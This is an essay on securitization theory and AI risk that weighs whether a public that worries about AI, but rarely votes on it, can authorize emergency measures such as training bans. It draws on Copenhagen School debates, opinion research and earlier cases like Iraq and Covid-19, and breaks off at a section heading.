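# Public worry about AI and its low priority among voters: can such an audience authorize emergency measures?

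## What securitization means and where the public comes in

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures beyond normal politics become acceptable. The concept comes from international relations, and Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked together at a peace research institute. Others have since applied the concept to migration, epidemics, climate change and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI).

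AI became a case for securitization theory when prominent researchers warned that advanced systems could end human life, and some of them asked for steps that governments rarely take in peacetime. Much of the public shares the worry, but very few people treat AI as an issue that decides their vote. Under the theory, emergency measures depend on an audience that accepts the threat. Whether this public can authorize them therefore depends on whether agreeing when asked, and doing nothing further, counts as acceptance.

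### The model in steps

In papers from 1989 and 1995, Wæver built on the philosopher John L. Austin's idea that some sentences change the world instead of describing it. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, marries by saying it. Wæver argued that the word "security" works the same way when a state's leaders use it, because they are claiming a right to do whatever is necessary to stop the danger. The public had little part in this first version. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson quote his 1995 remark that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so".

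The 1998 book added a condition: someone other than the speaker has to agree. The sequence then runs as follows.

1. A *securitizing actor* declares a threat and asks for measures against it. This is usually a person or body with authority, such as a minister or a government, though lobbyists and pressure groups can also play the part.
2. The declaration names a *referent object*, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. Most often it is a state. It can also be an economy, a religious community or a species.
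3. An *audience* hears the claim and accepts or rejects it. The audience consists of those whose acceptance the actor needs: the public, legislators, officials, experts or other governments.
4. If the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures, *extraordinary measures* become possible, that is, steps outside normal rules and procedures.

Until the third step succeeds, there is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Its success depends largely on the speaker's standing and the circumstances. If it fails, the issue stays in ordinary politics, where governments deal with it through laws and budgets and opponents argue with them openly.

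Terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a familiar example. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet societies accept traffic deaths as a given and respond with speed limits and seat-belt laws. President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the country and its way of life. Congress authorized military force within days and in October passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Wars and detention without trial followed. The public's role was to approve and, for the most part, not to object. This is an easy case for the theory because Americans that autumn both agreed to the measures and were preoccupied with the danger.

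Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought securitization mostly regrettable because it leaves less room for argument, and Wæver had already warned that power holders can use the security label to gain control over an issue. The audience's ability to refuse is therefore an important check. Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that many constitutions let a head of state who declares an emergency suspend some or all constitutional rights, and that leaders are tempted to exploit or invent crises. American presidents have narrower emergency powers, which come mainly from Congress and do not override constitutional rights. Congress has sometimes granted these powers in advance, before anyone had a particular threat in mind. A president who relies on such a statute needs no new vote, so the public's acceptance then matters chiefly as a limit on what the president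 dares to do.

### Ordinary rules and extraordinary measures for AI

The literature offers two tests for whether a measure is "extraordinary". The test in the 1998 book is procedural, and a measure meets it by going outside the normal bounds of politics. In a 2022 *Symposium introduction*, the security scholar Rita Floyd looks instead at the measure's content. She focuses on conduct that most reasonable people would find unacceptable if there were no relevant threat, largely because of the harm or violence it risks.

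Under both tests, a reporting duty passed by a legislature counts as ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, compare such duties to existing requirements in the drug and aviation industries. Their example is President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report how they trained the models and how the models performed in tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By contrast, they judge that securitization would probably be needed before a government or an intergovernmental agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

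A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation is also an extraordinary measure. It would forbid a lawful business and a line of research because of what they might lead to, and few people would tolerate that for a technology they thought safe. However, legislatures have banned asbestos and much else by ordinary statute without anyone speaking of an emergency, and a training ban that went through the usual committees and votes would be extraordinary only in content. Emergency powers over firms, such as an order to halt a training run or hand a data center to the state without new legislation, are extraordinary in both content and procedure. A mild duty imposed under an emergency law is harder to classify, because only the procedure is extraordinary.

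Floyd (2015) notes in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* that the Copenhagen School counts securitization as successful only when extraordinary measures follow, although much security policy is unexceptional. A country that accepted that AI threatens its survival and responded with licensing and inspections would not have securitized AI by this criterion. In *When is securitization morally required* (2024), Floyd argues that any duty to securitize rests on an earlier duty to put concrete but non-exceptional measures in place.

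Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells address the middle ground by separating threats from risks. Someone who speaks of a threat points to direct harm, often from an enemy, and asks for exceptional measures, while someone who speaks of a risk points to conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precaution and safety margins. They coded 25 American texts on AI and found both ways of talking inside the government. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In Biden's order the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. These counts show how institutions talk but not what any audience accepted. Still, they suggest caution in reading polls, because a person who grants that AI carries risks and favors "regulating" it has, on the plainest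 reading, endorsed ordinary law.

Extraordinary measures can also promote AI rather than restrain it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body to Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The danger here is a rival state, and the referent object is the nation.

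### When humanity is the referent object

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which one overarching threat covers many smaller securitizations on a scale above the state. With AI, the referent object is humanity. The best-known attempt is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based macrosecuritization. It is an incomplete example, though, because it specifies no particular measure, so a reader could accept all of it without authorizing anything.

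Macrosecuritization increases the number of audiences that have to agree. There is no world government, so the consent of one public or parliament binds only its own state, and a training ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Someone therefore has to persuade the government, the legislature and, to some degree, the public in each state that matters, and the governments then have to persuade one another. If five states must all agree and each independently has a 70 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five agree is about 17 percent (0.7⁵). In practice, one government may agree because its rivals have, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, though never higher than the chance for the most reluctant state.

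Loyalty is another obstacle. Buzan and Wæver argued that mid-sized collectives, such as nations, are more durable referent objects than humanity, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that this is because a nation has a clearly defined rival. The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed the failure of past macrosecuritizations on the pull of national security.

Still, the audiences do not all have to accept the same story. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first dismantled their biological weapons programs out of national interest and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. A government that required AI developers to stop their systems from helping with such weapons, purely to protect its own citizens, would also protect foreigners.

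Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the model can simply be extended to humanity as a whole. "Humanity" groups together people who differ widely in their exposure to extreme risks and their contribution to them, and a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They also worry about treating risks as threats. A threat is imminent and may pass, whereas the conditions for some future harm are always present, and measures against those conditions could spread without a natural limit. Their argument also bears on consent, because there is no parliament or survey of all humanity, so in practice a much smaller group accepts a threat on its behalf.

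### Four meanings of "public support"

Within a single country, most evidence of what the public accepts comes from polls, and people who cite them often confuse four things. The table defines each one and gives a count from an invented electorate of 100 voters debating a ban on training the largest AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Among the 100 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | The share who say, when asked, that something worries them | 75 worry about AI |
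| Policy support | The share who say, when asked, that they favor a given measure | 70 favor the ban |
| Salience | How much weight an issue has against other issues, above all when people vote | 1 names AI as the country's main problem |
| Mobilization | Costly action: voting on the issue, protesting, donating, organizing, contacting officials | 2 would change their vote over the ban |

Suppose two candidates run for office among 100 voters. Adams supports the ban and Baker opposes it. On everything else, the voters prefer Baker by 53 to 47. The ban is favored by 35 of Baker's 53 voters and 35 of Adams's 47, so if people voted on the ban alone, Adams would win by 70 to 30. But they also care about prices, health care, immigration and which party they belong to, and only two of Baker's 35 ban supporters care enough about the ban to switch to Adams. Baker loses those two votes by opposing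 a measure that 70 voters favor, and still wins by 51 to 49.

None of the 70 lied to the pollster. They do favor the ban, and they favor other things more.

If Baker had led by only 51 to 49, the same two voters would have put Adams in office, so even a tiny group can be worth courting in a close race. But if two of the 12 Adams voters who dislike the ban feel equally strongly, perhaps because they work for an AI company, they switch to Baker and the ban has no net effect on the result. A politician therefore needs to know how many people on each side care enough to switch, which the figure of 70 does not measure.

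The four measures also differ in how researchers obtain them. For concern and policy support, the interviewer raises the topic, and respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Researchers often measure salience with the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's main problem without offering a list of answers. An issue that everyone ranks sixth can therefore score zero. A low score shows that people put other problems first, not that they are indifferent. It also does not settle how they will vote, since someone who puts prices first but thinks the candidates are equally good on prices may choose between them based on AI.

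People can report high concern about AI in a poll without accepting a securitizing actor's claim about extinction. They may worry that AI will take jobs or invade privacy, but not believe that it threatens anyone's survival.

Polls since 2023 show high concern about AI and high support for policies to address it, but low salience and mobilization. The 1998 model allows two opposite readings of this pattern. In the model, an actor asks the audience to accept a threat and the measures against it. Majorities who say yes to both appear to have accepted them, and none of the four steps requires them to march or change their vote. But securitizing an issue also means claiming that it takes priority over the rest of politics, and people who don't name AI as the country's main problem are not behaving as if their survival depended on it. The choice between these readings depends on what counts as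 acceptance, which scholars have debated since the book came out.

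## What counts as an audience's acceptance: the debate since 1998

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made an audience's acceptance a condition of securitization. They wrote that an issue becomes a security issue "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they gave no rule for identifying the audience and left open whether acceptance means a belief, a vote or merely an absence of protest. They added that acceptance need not come from free discussion, because political order always rests on coercion as well as consent. A public that goes along because it sees no alternative might therefore count as having accepted.

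They were also unclear about whether emergency measures have to follow acceptance. In one passage, which Floyd quotes, they "do not push the demand so high" as to require an emergency measure. It is enough that someone has argued that the threat exists and that the argument has enough resonance to make such a measure legitimate. A page later they list emergency action among the components of securitization. Floyd reconciles the two passages by distinguishing a securitization's existence from its success. It exists once the audience accepts the threat, and it succeeds once extraordinary measures follow. If a public agrees and does nothing more, its agreement might be enough to bring a securitization into existence, but whether that securitization succeeds depends on what other people do.

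### Persuasion and the power to enable

Thierry Balzacq approached the problem through the philosophy of language in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005). Austin had distinguished what speakers do *in* saying something, such as marrying, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as frightening or convincing people, which depends on the listeners. Wæver had treated declaring something a security matter as an act of the first kind, and the 1998 book then added an audience that could reject the declaration. As Wertman and Kaunert recount in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), Balzacq argued that these two positions were incompatible. He reasoned that an act completed by speaking needs nobody's acceptance, so a declaration that does need it is an attempt at persuasion.

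The dilemma is slightly too simple, because some things people do with words require a response. Austin's own example was a bet, which is not on until somebody takes it. The original theory could therefore still hold if acceptance works like taking a bet. But acceptance would then be a definite act by a particular person or body, and vague approval among bystanders would not be enough.

Balzacq explains an audience's acceptance as the result of persuasion. He argues that whether persuasion succeeds depends on the context, on what the audience already fears and believes, and on how much power the speaker and the listeners each have. Leaders therefore choose when to speak and fit their words to their audience.

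He also distinguished moral support, the general backing of the public, from formal support, a decision by the institution whose mandate the government needs, such as a parliament's vote for war. He wrote that states can launch military action without the UN Security Council's support but not without their legislature's. On this view, an audience matters most when it can enable the measure, which the public usually can't do. Leaders still seek moral support because a government that loses its constituents' backing loses credibility, even if it wins the vote.

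Three years later Balzacq went further and argued that securitization sometimes happens without any audience's explicit assent. Officials can treat an issue as a threat through the tools they use, such as databases and the rules for sharing them, and nobody outside their agencies has to agree.

### Britain's decision to invade Iraq

In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008), Paul Roe adopted the distinction between moral and formal support and tested it on the British government's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

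Prime Minister Tony Blair had spent about a year arguing that Saddam Hussein's government endangered Britain, chiefly because of its supposed weapons of mass destruction. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier of intelligence about them. The weapons turned out not to exist, but the case still qualifies because securitization theory is about whether people accept a threat, not whether they are right to.

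Blair largely convinced the British public that Iraq posed a threat to the United Kingdom. LSE's *British political identity and Iraq* reports that polls before the invasion consistently found majorities who thought so. He was much less successful in winning support for the invasion. More than a million people marched against the war in London, and Strong (2012) describes Blair as overruling vociferous opposition from the wider public and from members of the governing party. The LSE article attributes this gap to the British view of the United Nations as an authority on security in its own right. The Security Council had not passed the further resolution that Blair wanted, so many people could believe Iraq was dangerous and still reject the invasion.

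Roe divides the process into two stages to account for this. In the "stage of identification", an actor tries to establish that something is a security matter at all, and the general public can help by giving moral support. In the "stage of mobilization", the actor seeks approval for extraordinary means of dealing with it. Here Roe finds Parliament's formal support more crucial than anything the public thinks. (Mobilization in Roe's sense is the state gearing up to respond, not voters protesting or donating.)

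On 18 March 2003, the House of Commons rejected, by 396 votes to 217, an amendment that called the case for war unproven, although 139 of Blair's Labour members voted for it. The House then approved, by 412 to 149, a motion to use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq. The invasion began two days later.

Parliament's vote on the invasion gave a yes or no answer to one measure on one date, which public opinion could not. British polls that winter gave very different results depending on whether the question assumed a UN resolution, and nobody could have said which result was the public's decision. Members of Parliament also voted by name and had to answer for their votes afterwards. Most importantly, a defeat would have had consequences that the large march in London did not. Blair had let it be known that he would resign if he lost, and British troops would probably have stayed out of the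 invasion.

The government did not legally need the vote, however. British ministers can take the country to war without Parliament's approval under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch. *Resort To Persuasive Authority* (2006) says the government set a novel precedent by holding a public debate in the Commons on whether to invade. Wertman and Kaunert cite the case as one in which Parliament's formal decision was "necessary and sufficient", but it was only politically necessary. Ministers made the Commons the formal audience by asking it, and they very likely asked because so many voters and Labour members objected. If so, the public's opposition changed who had to consent, though not the outcome. The precedent had some force later. In August 2013 the Commons refused by 285 to 272 to support strikes on Syria, and David Cameron, then prime minister, dropped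 the plan although no statute obliged him to.

Iraq is a single case, and war is an unusually clear-cut measure, but the case shows that far more people can accept a threat than accept the remedy proposed for it. A majority believed Iraq was a threat, but a minister who took that belief as consent to invade would have been wrong. Blair could go ahead without that consent because he had a majority in the Commons.

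### Four settings and a graded test

Roe had two audiences. Mark Salter, who published a study of Canadian airport security in the same year, thought that two were too few. Salter borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had analyzed everyday life as a kind of theater, and argued that the same claim about security plays differently on different stages. He distinguished four "settings":

- popular, where journalists, campaigners and politicians address the general public;
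- elite, where the listeners are ministers and other political decision-makers;
- technocratic, where officials and auditors apply the rules of their office;
- scientific, where academics and other experts judge the evidence.

Each setting has its own rules about who may speak, what they may say and what counts as a good reason. A preacher can warn the public of a moral danger but will not persuade people at a seminar on airport screening with the same argument.

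Salter also wanted to replace the yes-or-no verdict on securitization with degrees of success. He proposed four questions in 2008 and used much the same test in a 2011 chapter on failed counterterrorism programs:

1. Is the issue part of a wider political debate?
2. Does the audience accept that the threat is existential?
3. Does it accept the proposed remedy?
4. Does the securitizing actor receive new or emergency powers?

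His Canadian case shows why the steps need to be separated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Canada set up a public corporation, the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, to screen passengers. In 2005 and 2006 the authority asked for a larger role, including counterterrorism work and direct access to intelligence. An expert panel and the transport minister both accepted that terrorists threatened aviation but refused the extra powers. The auditor-general, whom the authority also tried to win over, assessed how well it did its existing job but declined to discuss whether that job should grow. The authority therefore succeeded on the second question but failed on the third and fourth.

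The public seemed willing to go further than the minister. A reporter for the *Journal de Montréal* had repeatedly walked into restricted areas of Montreal's airport. The authority did not guard any of the entrances the reporter used, yet the press and politicians blamed it. Salter took this as a sign that people expected the authority to be in charge of the whole airport, and concluded that a popular audience can push for wider powers as well as approve them. But the audience that mattered for the mandate was the minister, who still refused.

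In Salter's 2011 chapter, which Wertman and Kaunert summarize, it was the popular audience that refused. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research program to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorist plans. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld (the elite setting), the Pentagon's research agency (technocratic) and a review committee (scientific) backed it. The Senate, which Salter counts as the popular audience, rejected it in 2003.

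That label is questionable, since Roe would surely have called the Senate a formal audience because senators vote on budgets and laws. Senators can be both a formal and a popular audience if they refuse the money because their voters object. But the voters who make themselves heard in such a dispute are seldom typical. Salter notes that American librarians had an outsized effect on the public debate because of their standing on privacy and free speech. In the popular setting, the outcome may therefore depend on a small group that cares a great deal, while most people's opinions go unheard.

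The fourth question has also drawn objections. The security scholar Michael Williams asked whether a string of minor regulatory changes would count as success. Floyd thinks Salter can answer this, because he requires a new power and specifies who must receive it. But she objects that a case would still count as a success under the test if a government adopted a policy it wanted anyway and cited the threat for convenience.

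### Several audiences at once, and active ones

Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert's chapter, *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010), sorts audiences by their part in making policy, using three streams familiar from the study of how governments set their agendas. In the "problem" stream, a securitizing actor has to convince other decision-makers that the problem deserves attention. The "policy" stream consists of specialists and officials, who respond to arguments about evidence and efficiency. The "politics" stream includes the public mood, pressure groups, popular campaigns and election results, all of which can affect whether a proposal is adopted.

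Their example is a British plan from 2003 to hold asylum seekers in processing centers outside the European Union while officials examined their claims. The government failed to persuade colleagues and other political elites at home, its own asylum specialists, other EU governments, and significant parts of the European public, and the plan did not go ahead.

This is good evidence that one proposal can face several audiences, but it can't show which of them had a veto, because all of them refused. Nobody knows whether the plan would have survived with, say, the governments in favor and the public against. In their 2022 article, Wertman and Kaunert make a similar criticism of models of this kind, including Kaunert's own. They complain that these models list audiences without explaining why only some audiences' consent is essential. With no limit on the list, they write, multiple audiences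 become "a bottomless pit".

In all these accounts, the audience still only listens and then answers. Adam Côté challenged that view with a review of 32 empirical studies of securitization, first in the dissertation *Social Securitization Theory* (2015) and then in the article *Agents without agency* (2016). Côté examined who the audience was in each study and how it took part. The dissertation reports that audiences did more than accept or reject a securitizing move. They helped to shape what counted as a threat and which policies followed, in a continuing exchange with the securitizing actor. The article's title refers to the way securitization theory had given audiences a decisive role but nothing to do in it.

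Côté's conclusion sets a stricter standard for acceptance. If actor and audience work out securitization together, a public that only says yes to an interviewer has barely taken part. However, the evidence is biased toward active audiences, because scholars write case studies about disputes that left a record, such as hearings, campaigns and votes, and an audience that quietly went along leaves much less to study. The 32 cases establish that audiences can be active, which the older theory neglected, but they are weaker evidence that securitization requires an active audience.

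### Judging by what the actor does

Floyd drew the opposite lesson and removed the audience from the definition. A 2011 article had already called the audience "a normative concept in analytical disguise". In Floyd's view, the Copenhagen School's scholars included it in the theory because they wanted security policy to require consent, not because they had observed that it does. She later added that a consent requirement suits these scholars, most of whom dislike securitization, because it reduces the number of cases they have to recognize as securitization.

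Floyd proposes a different test. Securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or somebody acting on their instructions then changes their behavior, and they justify the change by pointing to the threat. The measures don't have to be extraordinary, and it doesn't matter what anybody else thinks of them.

Floyd's argument for dropping the audience starts from a definition of the securitizing move as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect the referent object, or both. The audience is whoever the speaker addresses, and its answer has no fixed relation to the outcome. If a government warns a hostile neighbor to stop some dangerous activity and the neighbor accepts the warning and stops, the government has no need to act, so in Floyd's terms acceptance makes the securitization fail. If the neighbor refuses, the government probably acts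 and the securitization succeeds. Governments sometimes act before anyone can answer, as when the United States warned North Korea in March 2013 against a nuclear attack and backed the warning with a large military exercise alongside South Korea.

Promises of protection are closer to the case of a domestic public. The people under threat may accept the promise, and the government may then keep it, break it or use it mainly for its own benefit. They may also reject it because they feel safe or don't trust this protector. A government that wants to win the next election may then drop the matter, or it may go ahead anyway, which Floyd calls paternalism. Because securitization can follow a refusal and may not follow acceptance, she concludes that acceptance should not be part of the definition.

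Floyd also counts as securitizing actors only those who can act on the threat or order others to. Anyone else, including a pressure group with a persuasive case, makes a "securitizing request" rather than a securitizing move. If a minister acts on the request, Floyd treats the minister as the securitizing actor, not as the pressure group's audience.

Critics reply that this leaves the audience with no role and abandons the idea that security is something people establish between them. Floyd anticipated the complaint and gave three answers. Scholars can still ask whether an audience influenced a particular case. A leader can rarely carry out a security policy alone, so must justify it at least to the people who execute it. And researchers can keep studying how pressure groups get a threat onto a government's agenda, as long as they treat that as a separate process. Côté called Floyd's argument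 a selective reading of the Copenhagen School. Wertman and Kaunert agree with Côté and hold that securitization cannot happen without the audience's approval.

Floyd's account better describes what happens. Governments do sometimes take drastic steps that hardly anyone has approved, and a theory that doesn't count this as securitization will miss some of the worst cases. But none of the three answers restores the audience's power to consent. Officials who carry out a policy may hear it justified without being able to withhold permission, and influencing a decision is less than having a say in it. A government that acted against the wishes of its whole population would pass Floyd's test as easily as one that had won a referendum. The test can therefore show that a government has carried out a security policy, but not that anyone authorized it.

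To decide whose consent a leader needs, Wertman and Kaunert distinguish *legal* audiences, whose approval the state's rules require, from *political* audiences, whose approval the securitizing actor or the audience itself perceives as necessary. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops to protect the kingdom. He first had to consult the religious establishment, an audience that a theory built around parliaments would have overlooked, and obtain a fatwa, a ruling under Islamic law. The fatwa authorized the entry of half a million soldiers.

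Under this scheme, a general public without a vote on the measure can still be an audience if the leader believes it is one. But such beliefs are hard to observe and can be wrong. A leader may hold back for fear of voters who would not have cared, or may take silence for approval and learn only at the next election that voters disapproved.

Suppose most people in a country agree that a threat is real and favor the proposed measures when asked, but never act on either view. The accounts differ widely on how much weight to give such a public.

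| Account | What a passive but agreeing public contributes |
|---|---|
| Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde | Possibly acceptance itself, if the public is the audience that counts; they set no minimum level of activity |
| Balzacq | Moral support, which protects a leader's credibility but does not enable the measure |
| Roe | Moral support for treating the issue as a security matter; the legislature decides on the means |
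| Salter | Acceptance of the threat and the remedy in one of four settings; new powers depend on the others |
| Léonard and Kaunert | A favorable public mood, which helps a proposal but cannot replace the consent of officials and specialists |
| Côté | Very little, because audiences in the case studies help to shape both the threat and the policy |
| Floyd | Nothing that securitization requires, though it may make a government more willing to act |
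| Wertman and Kaunert | Legitimacy, if the leader or the public itself believes that its backing is necessary |

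## Agreement without priority before AI: opinion research and four earlier threats

Securitization scholars disagree about what a passive public contributes, but they have rarely measured one. Opinion researchers began measuring passive publics in the 1950s. Their work helps explain why a majority can favor a policy for years without getting it, and why leaders sometimes take drastic steps with almost no public pressure.

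### The few who care about each issue

Many answers in opinion polls barely count as opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) examined the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some people held firm opinions that never changed, while the rest answered more or less at random. This model fit the data almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power.

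The political scientist Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions had caused much of the instability. Converse already had a partial answer. Respondents who had brought up a topic such as race relations unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same supposedly vague questions.

Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its *issue public*. None of the eight issue publics in the study included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20 percent. They overlapped only loosely, so someone who cared about race might ignore foreign aid. Converse thought a controversy had political effects, such as letters to newspapers and changed votes, only within its issue public.

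Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, used a narrower definition that included only people who feel passionately about an issue. They think about the issue often, see larger differences between the candidates on it, choose between presidential candidates partly because of it, and seldom change their minds about it. Most Americans belong to very few such groups.

Converse's model also offers a rough way to read a poll. Suppose 70 percent of respondents say they favor a ban on some technology, and everyone without a real opinion is equally likely to say yes or no. Then at least 40 percent must really favor the ban. If exactly 40 percent do and nobody really opposes it, the other 60 percent split evenly and add 30 points. Any real opponents would have to be matched by additional real supporters. But people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, so those without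 an opinion may say yes more than half the time. If they say yes 70 percent of the time, the result requires no real supporters. Asking the same people again a few months later would help distinguish these possibilities.

Whether caring about an issue changes votes is less settled than Krosnick's findings suggest. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, studied American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 that asked respondents how important various issues were to them. The importance ratings added little or nothing to how well people's opinions predicted their votes, whatever the question format, sample or coding scheme. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, also reports doubts about how well stated importance predicts votes. People may be poor judges of what influences them. If so, their actions on an issue are better evidence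 of its salience than their answers to pollsters.

### Quiet issues and who gains from them

In *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970), Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described public attitudes to the early European Community as a *permissive consensus*, meaning broad, passive agreement that allows leaders to act but doesn't require them to. Most people vaguely approved of integration and few followed it, so governments could negotiate much as they liked.

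Oppermann and Viehrig (2008), in *Issue Salience and the Domestic Legitimacy Demands of European Integration*, treat this acquiescence as a form of legitimacy that works only while an issue's salience is low. Once voters pay attention, a government needs their explicit endorsement. Between 1992 and 2005, an average of 16.6 percent of British respondents named Europe among the most important issues, compared with 3.7 percent of Germans, and the British share reached 43 percent just before the 1997 election. Over those years, Germany was known for compromise in European negotiations and Britain for obstruction. Oppermann and Viehrig present the comparison only as a check that the idea is plausible, because they chose the two countries for their contrast and the poll questions differed somewhat between them.

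Passive consent can also end. Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argue that elections and referendums made European integration a contested issue and made public and party preferences decisive. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution that their governments had signed. A government that bases extraordinary measures on a permissive consensus faces a similar risk. If that consensus depends on inattention, the measures themselves may end it, because people notice when a government shuts businesses or sends soldiers abroad.

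Inattention also helps those who want to block a measure. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on hostile takeovers. Few voters followed the subject, and the managers of large companies mostly got the rules they wanted. They had expertise that politicians lacked, and they often sat on the working groups that drafted the rules. Culpepper found that these advantages helped much less when an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, because politicians then had to worry about voters.

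Lindberg and Scheingold's account suggests that low salience frees leaders to act, while in Culpepper's account it frees business to resist them. Both can be right, depending on whether business supports the measure. Much of European business wanted a common market, so governments that pursued one met little organized opposition. But if a powerful industry opposes a measure, a passive majority will not punish politicians for dropping it.

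In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education and law enforcement, and compared it with what the state had done. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Opinion still had a strong effect, since states were much more likely to have a policy where it was more popular, but a bare majority was not reliably enough for the majority to get its way. Matches were more common on policies that received more press coverage, which was the study's measure of salience.

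Later work has similar findings. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the deficit with newer data but reports some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were also more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. Matsusaka (2025) finds that legislators voted with majority opinion only 66 percent of the time. These studies cover ordinary policies and give no reason to expect that a majority could more easily obtain an extraordinary one.

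### Measuring attention that comes and goes

Salience also changes over time, often faster than opinions do. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and may be serious, but only specialists and campaigners notice it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
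3. They realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened by the price.
5. The issue drops out of view, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority and arose from arrangements that benefited many others. But the agencies and programs set up in the second stage usually survive the fifth. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked part of this against the record of American government reorganizations and found that organizational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Governments may therefore have only a short time to act, but the results can last.

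Researchers usually track these swings with the most-important-problem question. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003; journal version 2005), Wlezien argues that the question confuses how much people care about an issue with its problem status, or how badly things are going. National defense, for example, can be important without being a problem if the country is secure. Wlezien treats an "important problem" as the product of importance and problem status, and the most important problem as the issue with the highest product.

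A hypothetical voter gives prices an importance of 5 and defense an importance of 3. She considers prices a mild problem, rated 2, and defense a serious one, rated 4. The products are 10 and 12, so she answers "defense". Inflation then picks up, and she raises her problem rating for prices to 3. Their product rises to 15 and she answers "prices", although she cares about defense as much as before and thinks it is in just as bad a state.

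Real answers behave in much this way. Wlezien found that in American data from 1973 to 2000, two simple indicators, one for the economy and one for hostility toward Russia, together accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers and just under 60 percent of the variation in foreign policy answers. Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, some of which is sampling error. Wlezien also tested whether politicians followed opinion on defense spending more closely when more people named defense as the main problem. The raw figures showed no such effect, but a weak one, at the edge of statistical significance, appeared after Wlezien removed the part due to changing conditions.

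Rewording the question does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that people gave very similar answers whether asked for the most important "problem" or the most important "issue". Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, suggests that some respondents may name whatever dominates the national agenda rather than what matters most to them. When 4 percent of Americans named terrorism in 2014, the polling firm Gallup warned that this did not mean people thought terrorism unimportant.

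### Four threats compared

Four earlier threats show how support, priority and action combined in practice. The figures are American except where the table says otherwise.

| Threat | Support for action | Named as the main problem | Mobilization | Measures obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race, 1980–84 | About 70 percent for a freeze | Well behind unemployment in 1982 | About a million marchers in New York; ballot victories in nine states | A nonbinding House resolution, but no freeze |
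| Climate change | 69 percent for carbon neutrality by 2050 (2023) | Usually a few percent | Millions worldwide in the September 2019 strikes | Ordinary laws; emergency declarations in many countries, mostly without new powers |
| Terrorism after 11 September 2001 | 92 percent for invading Afghanistan | 46 percent in October 2001 | Little organized pressure | War, wider surveillance, detention without trial |
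| Covid-19, spring 2020 | 71 percent for closing most businesses | About one in eight in March, over four in ten in April | Many people stayed home unprompted; small protests against closures | Stay-at-home orders, business closures, travel bans |

The support figures are not strictly comparable, because a respondent gives up less by favoring a climate target 27 years away than by accepting that a local employer must close tomorrow.

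#### Terrorism

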